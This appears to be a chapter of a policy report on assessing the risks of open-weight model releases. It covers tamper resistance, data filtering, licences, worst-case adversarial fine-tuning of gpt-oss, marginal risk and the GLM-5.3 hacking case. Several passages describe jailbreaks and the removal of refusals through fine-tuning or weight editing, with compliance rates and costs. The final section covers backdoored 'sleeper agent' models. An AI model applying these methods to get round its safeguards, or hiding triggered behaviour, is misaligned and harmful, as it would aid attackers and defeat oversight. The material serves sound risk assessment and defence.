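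The results so far are modest. Researchers can measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that dozens of steps have consistently been enough to undo leading safety-training and unlearning methods. Papers that propose a new defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute likewise says that a few dozen examples can undo current methods in minutes.

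One reason is that each defence is trained against a narrow range of attacks, and the attacker can choose a different one. The defences that hold up better tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives a developer in a competitive market a reason not to use them. The gap between the inventors' figures and everyone else's also matters to an assessor, because a developer can honestly report strong tamper resistance and still be wrong, having tested only the attacks it had thought of.

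No tamper-resistance method can make it impossible to remove a model's safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model with enough data and computing. Tamper resistance can increase the amount needed, but at present that amount is still small.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned dangerous material, there is less to uncover once its refusals are removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents relevant to biological threats. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject.

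The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance. Filtering took less than one percent of the computing used to train the models, but it also removed many harmless documents. Both accounts come from people close to the project, since the Institute took part in it and O'Brien is a co-author of Casper's review. Anthropic has separately reported that filtering reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones.

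This is the most encouraging result on any safeguard inside a downloadable file, but a model can use information that it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models text containing the answers, such as a scientific paper, the models answered questions about biological threats effectively. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a search engine or a folder of textbooks. A filtered model may still be worse at finding the right paper and judging it, as a person who knows no biology would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

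Undoing the filter may also be cheap, even if it takes thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that this many steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting good training material on the missing subject may be harder for an attacker, but researchers do not yet know how much of an obstacle that is. They also do not know whether filters must become stricter as models grow, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* were less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open.

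Filtering training data seems to work when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works badly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply, and for very narrow topics. How the filtering is done also matters, and a later study judged the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model ignorant of a danger may fail to recognise when someone is using it for a malicious purpose.

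Hacking is a particularly hard case because finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to fix. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the difficulty. Before the release, the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report (2026). It also trained a version without the cuts for comparison. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

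The comparison with an otherwise similar model is unusually informative, since most developers say only that they filtered something. The model with the cuts failed 19 percent of tasks, compared with 9.5 percent for the model without them. But hacking ability still rose by almost 48 points from one release to the next, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the rise that would otherwise have happened. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the new model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, much of it in programming. The cuts could therefore affect only what the model learned after K3, and general programming practice alone evidently made it a better hacker.

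Moonshot's figures don't show how much work it would take to restore the missing material. Anyone with the weights can try, and the 90.5 percent version is a rough guide to what they might achieve. Refusals probably won't do much to stop them. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. If K3.1 Pro is similar, Moonshot's nine-and-a-half-point cut to its ability does more than its refusals to limit what a hacker gets from the download.

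### What the licences forbid

A licence is the only safeguard that people cannot remove by altering the model file, because it is separate from the file. Llama's licences combine terms on copying and naming with an acceptable-use policy. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, requires people who pass on the model to keep a copyright notice, and requires users to follow the policy and obey the law, including trade rules. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy by doing so. The forbidden uses include terrorism, child exploitation, fraud, malicious code, illegal weapons, military work and espionage, and passing off the model's output as written by a human.

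Meta's newer releases have different licences. Muse Glimmer uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which forbids no particular purpose, so a user who does harm with the model may break the law but does not break the licence. Muse Spark Open uses the Muse Model License. In its announcement, Meta says this licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free and presumably require others to pay or make a separate agreement.

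The stricter Llama terms did little to restrain users unwilling to follow them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had used a Llama model to build a tool for military purposes. Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, correctly replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but this had no effect on the copies the researchers already held. Transformer asked Meta how and how often it enforced its terms, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement.

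This violation was also unusually easy to discover, because the researchers had described their work in published papers. To enforce a licence, a company must learn of the breach, identify the person responsible, and find a court able to act against them. In the Chinese case, Meta knew about the breach and who was responsible, but still had no practical remedy. If a fraudster working alone at home broke the licence, the company would usually never find out.

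The licence terms do restrain some organisations, though mainly ones that were unlikely to be the worst misusers. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow the American military to use its models. Transformer regards this as a distraction, and perhaps it was, but an exemption is useful only to someone who was respecting the ban. Defence contractors have reason to respect it, because they have lawyers, assets within reach of American courts and contracts to lose. A licence also gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to take down a copy that breaks the terms. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing which model another was derived from, which could help to identify such copies, but they also note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that break even the sites' own rules.

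### The comparison with closed models

Defenders of open release reply that closed models have the same weaknesses, and considerable evidence supports them. People have jailbroken ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, whether a model was open or closed did not explain how safe it was. The best results came from Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. Presenting a harmful request as research raised the compliance rate across the whole sample from 17 to 42 percent. Chang and colleagues cite another study in which persistent attackers beat most of twelve defences more than 90 percent of the time.

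Closed models can be fine-tuned too. Gomes points out that one of the two models in Qi's experiment was closed, and that the researchers undid its safety training through a service that OpenAI itself sold. Gomes therefore argues that restricting the publication of weights does not address the more fundamental vulnerability.

Suppose somebody finds a prompt that gets a closed model to give advice on weapons. Once the company notices, it can change its filters for every user, close the account, and search its records for other people who used the same prompt. The attacker may open a new account or find a new prompt, but has to keep doing so. The same prompt would keep working on a downloaded copy for as long as anyone keeps the file.

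A paid fine-tuning service allows similar control because the customer never receives the altered weights. The company can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model before the customer uses it, keep filters around it and delete it. These safeguards can fail, and Casper and colleagues count detecting cleverly disguised training data among the unsolved problems. But they give the company repeated chances to detect misuse, which a developer of open weights doesn't have after the download.

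*Guardrails Under Test* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of complete withdrawal, because the company could cut off access to it over a government's security concerns.

The size of this difference depends on the company. One that keeps few records and is slow to answer reports loses much of its advantage, and a weak closed model with poor monitoring may be easier to misuse than a well-filtered open one. The difference is also smaller when one answer is enough to cause harm than when a project takes weeks of help, which gives a company time to notice. Publishing the weights permanently removes the developer's ability to patch the model, revoke access and detect misuse, whether it would have done these well or badly.

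### What "strong safeguards" can mean for a file

How strong a safeguard is depends on who it has to withstand. The clinic from the earlier example cares how the unaltered model behaves with frightened patients, careless staff and the occasional prankster. For the clinic, good refusals and a good filter are strong safeguards, and Meta's statement about Muse Spark Open may be true and useful.

The same statement gives the clinic's neighbours very little information about the risk from a criminal who has the file. They need to know how much time, money and skill it takes to undo the safeguards, and what the model can do afterwards. A developer could report both. For example, it could state that a skilled team with a given budget had removed the refusals, trained the model on the missing subject and given it search tools, and that the modified model still could not do more than a stated level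 of harm. If the modified model could do more, the quality of the original refusals would matter little, since removing refusals has so far taken minutes or a few hundred dollars.

Meta's framework partly accounts for this by committing the company to train a model on the dangerous subject before deciding whether to publish the weights. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

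## How to judge a release by worst-case tests and marginal risk

Adversarial fine-tuning before release matters because publishing a model's weights also releases every model that others can make from them. An assessor who tests only the original model learns how it behaves when users don't modify it.

If the original model explains how to grow a pathogen when someone asks plainly, altered versions can presumably do the same. A good test result is much less informative, because the model may have refused to give an answer it could produce. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and want developers to look for an upper bound by tampering with the weights.

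A worst-case test evaluates the most harmful version of a model that others could realistically make from its weights. The test is limited to realistic attackers because one with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch, without using published weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams able to retrain the whole model, and organisations with money and expertise close to the developer's own. An assessor cannot judge each group only by what it could do by itself, because ordinary users can download versions that professionals have already altered. The test should therefore assume the most capable attacker who is likely to share the altered model.

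### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss before publishing it. The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They worked on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model and used the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

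Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They gave high scores for complying with dangerous requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability to answer difficult science questions.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They gave it public question sets, data prepared with specialists, and practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They made the practice material by having o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures.

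Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could type commands, use security tools and browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. OpenAI's risk framework also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

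The altered model did much better than the original on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. Testing only the published file would have missed this ability. However, the altered model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on material made for the purpose.

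The hacking scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and the altered model did not try the browser in 74 percent of attempts. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks. It failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and seldom because it lacked security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker can make that many attempts unnoticed when searching published code for flaws, but would struggle to do so against a monitored live system.

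They compared these results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the others. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, often by a small margin. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

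According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The comparison with the other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm and so probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead. The comparison with o3 is less useful for estimating what the release added, because nobody outside OpenAI could use o3 without its refusals. Wallace and colleagues treat the version without refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the released o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

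The test could also have missed ways to make gpt-oss more dangerous. The training data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Better software around the model might also correct its poor time management and its tendency to give up early. The weights stay the same after release while the available tools improve, so a worst-case result describes what a strong attacker could do at the time of the test.

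### What Meta tested instead

In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described two trials of Llama 3.1 with human participants. In one, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking exercises first without the largest Llama model and then with it. In the other, pairs of volunteers spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others had Llama as well. Meta found no significant improvement from the model in either trial.

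Trials with people have an advantage over OpenAI's benchmarks because they directly measure how much a model helps a novice, while a high score on written biology questions may not mean that it would. But Meta did not fine-tune the model for harm before testing it. Wallace and colleagues make this criticism of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, for which Meta and Google reported how often the released versions refused unsafe prompts.

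Meta again left out malicious fine-tuning in its report on Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model released in September 2025. Meta concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, which was plausible for a model of this size when larger open-weight models were available. But two models that score alike as released can gain different amounts from further training, and the report did not cover this. Meta's current framework improves on both reports by providing for such training.

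Combining the two methods would give better evidence than either alone. A developer could give volunteers the most harmful version of a model that it can make, then compare their results with those of people who have the internet and the best model already available.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that lists the symptoms of anthrax adds almost nothing, because any medical encyclopaedia does the same. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it. Suppose the worry is that fraudsters will use an open-weight model to imitate people's voices on the telephone:

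1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here a fraudster copies a grandson's voice and asks his grandmother for money.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already impersonate relatives, and some use closed voice-copying services.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual transfers.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes matters worse, for example by making the fraud cheaper or more convincing than it already is.
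5. Consider how easily people can defend against the added risk. Families can agree on a password, but they first have to know about the fraud.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly banks will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most skipped some of them. In several areas, including biological weapons and hacking, they thought the research at the time was too weak to show how much risk open models added. They considered the evidence stronger for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

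The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, adopted the same approach in a report to the president in July 2024. It compared the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights with those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew. Its judgement was about the models of 2024, so it gives little support to a release in 2026, though the same reasoning would still apply with new measurements.

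The marginal approach protects a developer from blame for dangers that already existed, but it also makes the verdict depend on the date. The same model file may add a lot of risk in June and very little in October if someone else has published a better model by then. This fits the hazard claim, because the verdict changes with the other models available, regardless of who the developer is. However, a developer can change the baseline with its own earlier releases, as Z.ai did when GLM-5.2 became part of the baseline for GLM-5.3.

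### Marginal benefit

Assessors should judge the benefits the same way, by asking what a release makes possible that closed models and earlier open models do not.

Some research cannot be done through a closed service. Scientists who study how a model represents ideas internally need its weights, and so do people who develop tamper resistance. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its Model Transparency team relies on open weights for some of its work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims more thoroughly when they can run and alter the model. Much of this research can use an older or smaller model, though, so a new release adds benefit mainly for questions that depend on its greater ability. For example, researchers cannot use Llama 2 to find out whether very capable models hide their reasoning.

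A hospital that does not want its patient records to leave the building can run an open-weight model entirely on its own machines, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model once the hospital has checked it. How much a particular release adds depends on whether the hospital can run it. A small model may be good enough for summarising notes and needs far less equipment than one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

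The savings can be large, and they benefit criminals as well as small security firms. On one of AISI's simulated network attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack, so its lower price partly reflects weaker performance. But on tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

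Security teams also need models that can be used for work that looks alarming. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for defence after American models refused its requests. Defenders investigating an attack have to work out what malicious code does, and a closed model's filters may misclassify this as an attack. The incident is a good example of a marginal benefit because the defenders had already tried the American models without success.

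Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that supporters of openness set the spreading of power against the risk of misuse. This benefit is the hardest to measure. Tse and colleagues add that communities can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. A government or business that can run its own model is less exposed if a supplier raises prices or cuts off access. But running the largest models still takes expensive chips from a few manufacturers, and only a few companies can afford to train them. The first good open-weight model does more to spread power than the tenth, unless the tenth comes from a different country, has a freer licence or runs on cheaper machines.

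Developers sometimes apply the marginal test only to the risks. If a model adds no dangerous ability because other models already have it, then it probably adds little useful ability, since the same skills in biology and programming can be used for good or harm. The developer can still claim a lower price, better privacy or more competition as benefits. But it should count only the benefits the model adds to what people could already do, as it does with the risks.

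### Ten small steps

Repeated marginal comparisons can permit a large increase in risk. Imagine a rule that lets a developer publish a model if it raises the risk of a serious attack by no more than 10 percent over the open-weight models already available. Ten developers publish in turn, and each model raises the risk by 5 percent. All ten pass. Starting from an index of 100, the risk afterwards is

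100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

or 63 percent higher than at the start. Each developer truthfully reported no significant increase, but every release became part of the baseline for the next. Had the developers all compared their models with the original index of 100, the second release would already have failed, at just over 110.

Noisy tests make the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their measurements had margins of error of several percentage points. A developer whose model had really improved by that much could mistake the increase for chance and report that the model was about as capable as the previous one.

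Each developer was arguably still right about its own decision. When the tenth model came out, the ninth was already available, so withholding the tenth would have reduced the risk by only about 5 percent. But a government or an industry cannot use the marginal test to decide where the whole series should stop, because the test measures only the risk added by a single release.

A fixed threshold deals with this more directly. Suppose the developers agree not to publish any model that takes the index above 150. The eighth release brings it to 148 and the ninth would bring it to 155, so the ninth developer has to stop. Any limit on a gradual increase will stop somebody whose own step was small, so that developer may complain that its model adds no more than each of the previous eight did. Tse and colleagues use thresholds of this kind, which they call red lines, and OpenAI's "High" level serves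 a similar purpose. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

Fixed thresholds also have weaknesses. Nobody can measure the risk of a serious attack as precisely as an index suggests, so developers set thresholds on test scores or on descriptions of what a model can do. A threshold also achieves less once one developer has ignored it. If somebody publishes a model at 170, the ninth developer can say that its model at 155 adds no risk. A marginal comparison then describes the effect of the next release better than the threshold does, though the threshold still shows that the situation has become dangerous.

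Society can also become harder to attack between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent each time, ten releases leave the index at about 98, slightly below where it began. Tse and colleagues therefore want the threshold to take account of how well a society can withstand harm. This is a fair reply for software, because attackers can't use a fixed flaw against the updated version. It is weaker where the defence is a vaccine or hospital that takes years to develop or build.

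The most sensible approach is to apply both tests. The worst-case version of a model should stay below a fixed level of danger, and the developer should report how much risk it adds compared with both the latest available models and those available on a fixed earlier date.

### GLM-5.3 and the choice of baseline

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory known to have justified such a delay on safety grounds.

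Anthropic published its own tests a month after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to trusted security teams. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed figures. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A gap of six attempts could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks that involved taking control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 percent and Mythos Preview at 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

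An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day, and personally spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is more worrying than the benchmark scores because the bugs were new and the model needed little human help, though it was a single session run by an expert.

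Anthropic then tried to get past the model's refusals in simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 complied 64 percent of the time when the researchers told it the task was part of an authorised security exercise, and 92 percent when they wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. After they edited the weights to remove the refusals, it complied every time and did no worse on science questions. The editing took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience could do it for about $1,200.

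Other testers used ExploitBench too, and their scores look very different.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Vonk reports | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| CAISI, as Vonk reports | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| Z.ai, as Baptista and Chen report | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks across all attempts. They also used different comparison models. A threshold such as "no more than 50 percent on ExploitBench" would therefore mean little without the scoring method and the number of attempts.

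CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, and about four months behind the best American models. Whether the release added much risk depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added no new capability compared with closed models, but it was a large advance over what a criminal could already download. CAISI had scored one of those downloadable models, Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, at 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to NIST.

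The second comparison is better for judging misuse. Anthropic and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, and an ordinary criminal cannot get them in that form. The baseline should include only what attackers can actually get from closed models, allowing for jailbreaks, bans and the risk of being caught. By that standard, Fasano and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They also accept that the same abilities can help defenders.

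Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. It also describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" without mentioning Z.ai's two-week delay, as Vonk points out. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells chips that can run anyone's models, and its chief executive wants more open American models. These interests don't show that any measurement is wrong, but they are reasons to prefer testers who sell neither models nor chips. CAISI's results support Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable for an open-weight model, but make it look further behind the best closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 able to complete 3 of 13 multi-stage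 attacks at least once, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model.

Results from shortly before had been more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites British and American government tests from July in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so on 20 on average. The article suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat. That was a reasonable inference about Kimi K3, but within about two months Anthropic had recorded 50 complete attacks by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

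### How long defenders have

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI measured this lag in hacking ability by testing the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, the lag was nearly seven months. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

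AISI considers the result from the simulated networks weaker because it used only a few of them. These networks also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so a model that completes one could not necessarily break into such a company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so its figures are not a worst-case test.

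AISI also cautioned that the lag before GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit-building tests about five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

Defenders with access to the closed model can do a lot in that time. Fasano and colleagues say the security teams using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But organisations also have to install the fixes, and a small hospital may take longer than five months.

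### Misuse so far

People are known to have misused open-weight models to make child sexual abuse images. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had appeared on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. The people making such images favoured open image models, which they could run and fine-tune on their own computers without anyone watching. Open weights clearly added risk here, because a closed service could have blocked the requests and reported the user.

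The public record is thinner for language models. In July 2025 the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and ran the commands it got back. These commands collected information about the victim's computer and copied documents. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. This was real misuse by a serious attacker, but it is weak evidence of marginal risk, because a competent programmer could have written the commands by hand and the attackers used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, not one on their own machines.

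A month later, the security firm ESET announced it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss to write its attack code. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

The small number of confirmed cases of misuse is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI can search its records for customers who misuse ChatGPT and publish what it finds, but nobody has such records for a downloaded model, so public reports will tend to understate the misuse of open-weight models compared with closed ones. The past record is also weak evidence about abilities that open-weight models acquired only in August 2026.

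### When a mistake cannot be undone

A developer that delays a release can still publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area when the decision would be permanent and better information might arrive later. They showed that the chance to learn makes waiting more valuable, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

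The same reasoning gives a rough rule for model releases. Let *B* be the total benefit of publishing a model and *b* the part of it that a delay would lose. Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause a serious harm of size *H*, and *q* the probability that tests during the delay would reveal this if it were true. Waiting is better when

*pq*(*H* − *B*) > (1 − *pq*)*b*

The left side is the expected gain from finding the danger and not publishing, which avoids the harm but gives up the benefit. The right side is the expected loss from publishing late in all other cases.

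Suppose the benefit is 100, the loss from delay is 4, and the possible harm is 1,000 with a probability of 2 percent. If the tests have an even chance of detecting the danger, the left side is 9 and the right side is just under 4, so the developer should wait. If the tests would detect it only one time in ten, the left side falls to 1.8 and the developer should publish at once. In this example, the permanence of a release justifies a delay only if the tests are likely enough to detect the danger.

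A company can withdraw a closed service after the first signs of trouble, which changes the calculation. If that limited the harm to 100, delaying the launch for even the better tests would gain at most 1, which is less than the delay would lose. A company can therefore reasonably launch a closed service on evidence that would be too weak to justify publishing the same weights.

The rule leaves out some harms and benefits. A delay is not fully reversible, because the patients, researchers and security teams who could have used the model in the meantime do not get that time back. The harm from a release may also fade as people fix the flaws the model can exploit, although instructions for making a pathogen stay useful for much longer. A delay can reduce the harm even if the tests find nothing, provided defenders use the time.

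Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's refusals, but this could do little against an attacker who could remove them for a few thousand dollars. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, say that security partners also examined the model in controlled settings before the weights came out. That was more useful, because any flaws they found and fixed would stay fixed after the release. But two weeks is short compared with the five months that defenders had with Mythos Preview.

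Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses one of their red lines. They say that if the developer discovers this only after publishing the model, the response has to come from hosting sites, software makers and possible victims.

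## When the developer's conduct counts as evidence about the model

Anthropic measured GLM-5.3's hacking skill without asking Z.ai for anything, because it could download the model. This kind of testing is the best argument for the evidence claim, which is that an assessor can establish a model's safety without relying on what is known about its developer. If anyone can test the model, nobody has to trust the developer's claims about it, and the developer's reputation should not affect the assessment.

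### What outsiders can do with the file

Outside testers of a closed model depend on the company that runs it, which decides who gets access, can change the model between tests, and may use filters that hide what the model would do without them. With downloaded weights, two laboratories can confirm that they have the same file, run the same tests and debate any difference in the results. They can also remove the model's refusals, retrain it on a dangerous subject and examine its internal calculations.

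In a November 2025 study, the security firm CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines, so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. On ordinary programming requests, the model wrote code with severe security flaws 19 percent of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27 percent.

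CrowdStrike thought of trying politically sensitive words because it knew that DeepSeek was a Chinese company, subject to Chinese rules on political content. But the result does not depend on that knowledge, since anyone with the weights can repeat the test without knowing who developed the model.

Outsiders have to test the version that people run. The software company Unsloth offers compressed copies of Meta's model in *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, and its instructions for home use are for a copy with the weights rounded to roughly four bits each. Such a copy has a different checksum from the original and may behave slightly differently.

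Timing is a more serious limitation. The public can download a model only after the developer has published it, and by then nobody can recall it. Anthropic's results on GLM-5.3 came out a month after the weights did. Results at that stage help a hospital choose a model or a government prepare its defences, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish. Before release, all the evidence comes from the developer and the testers it invites, so the developer's honesty matters most for that decision, which can't be reversed.

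### What a download does not reveal

Outsiders cannot see the training data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on what they disclose, and its *Meta Transparency Report*, which covers Llama 4, gave Meta 5 of the 20 points for training data. Meta disclosed how much data it used and some broad kinds of source, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. It did not disclose which public datasets it used, how it filtered them or what subjects they covered, and it named no outside party with access to the data.

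For many purposes, an assessor doesn't need to know what data a model was trained on. For example, they can test its knowledge of virology by asking it virology questions. The training data matter more when a model might contain something that ordinary testing would miss.

The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anyone who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

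More testing will not always settle whether a model is safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient tester could find by querying the model, provided that standard digital signatures are secure. The trigger works like a signature that only the trainer can produce. For one simple class of models, the paper also proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who reads the weights. Nobody has proved this second result for large language models, but no known method can clear a model of 816 billion parameters of every possible backdoor.

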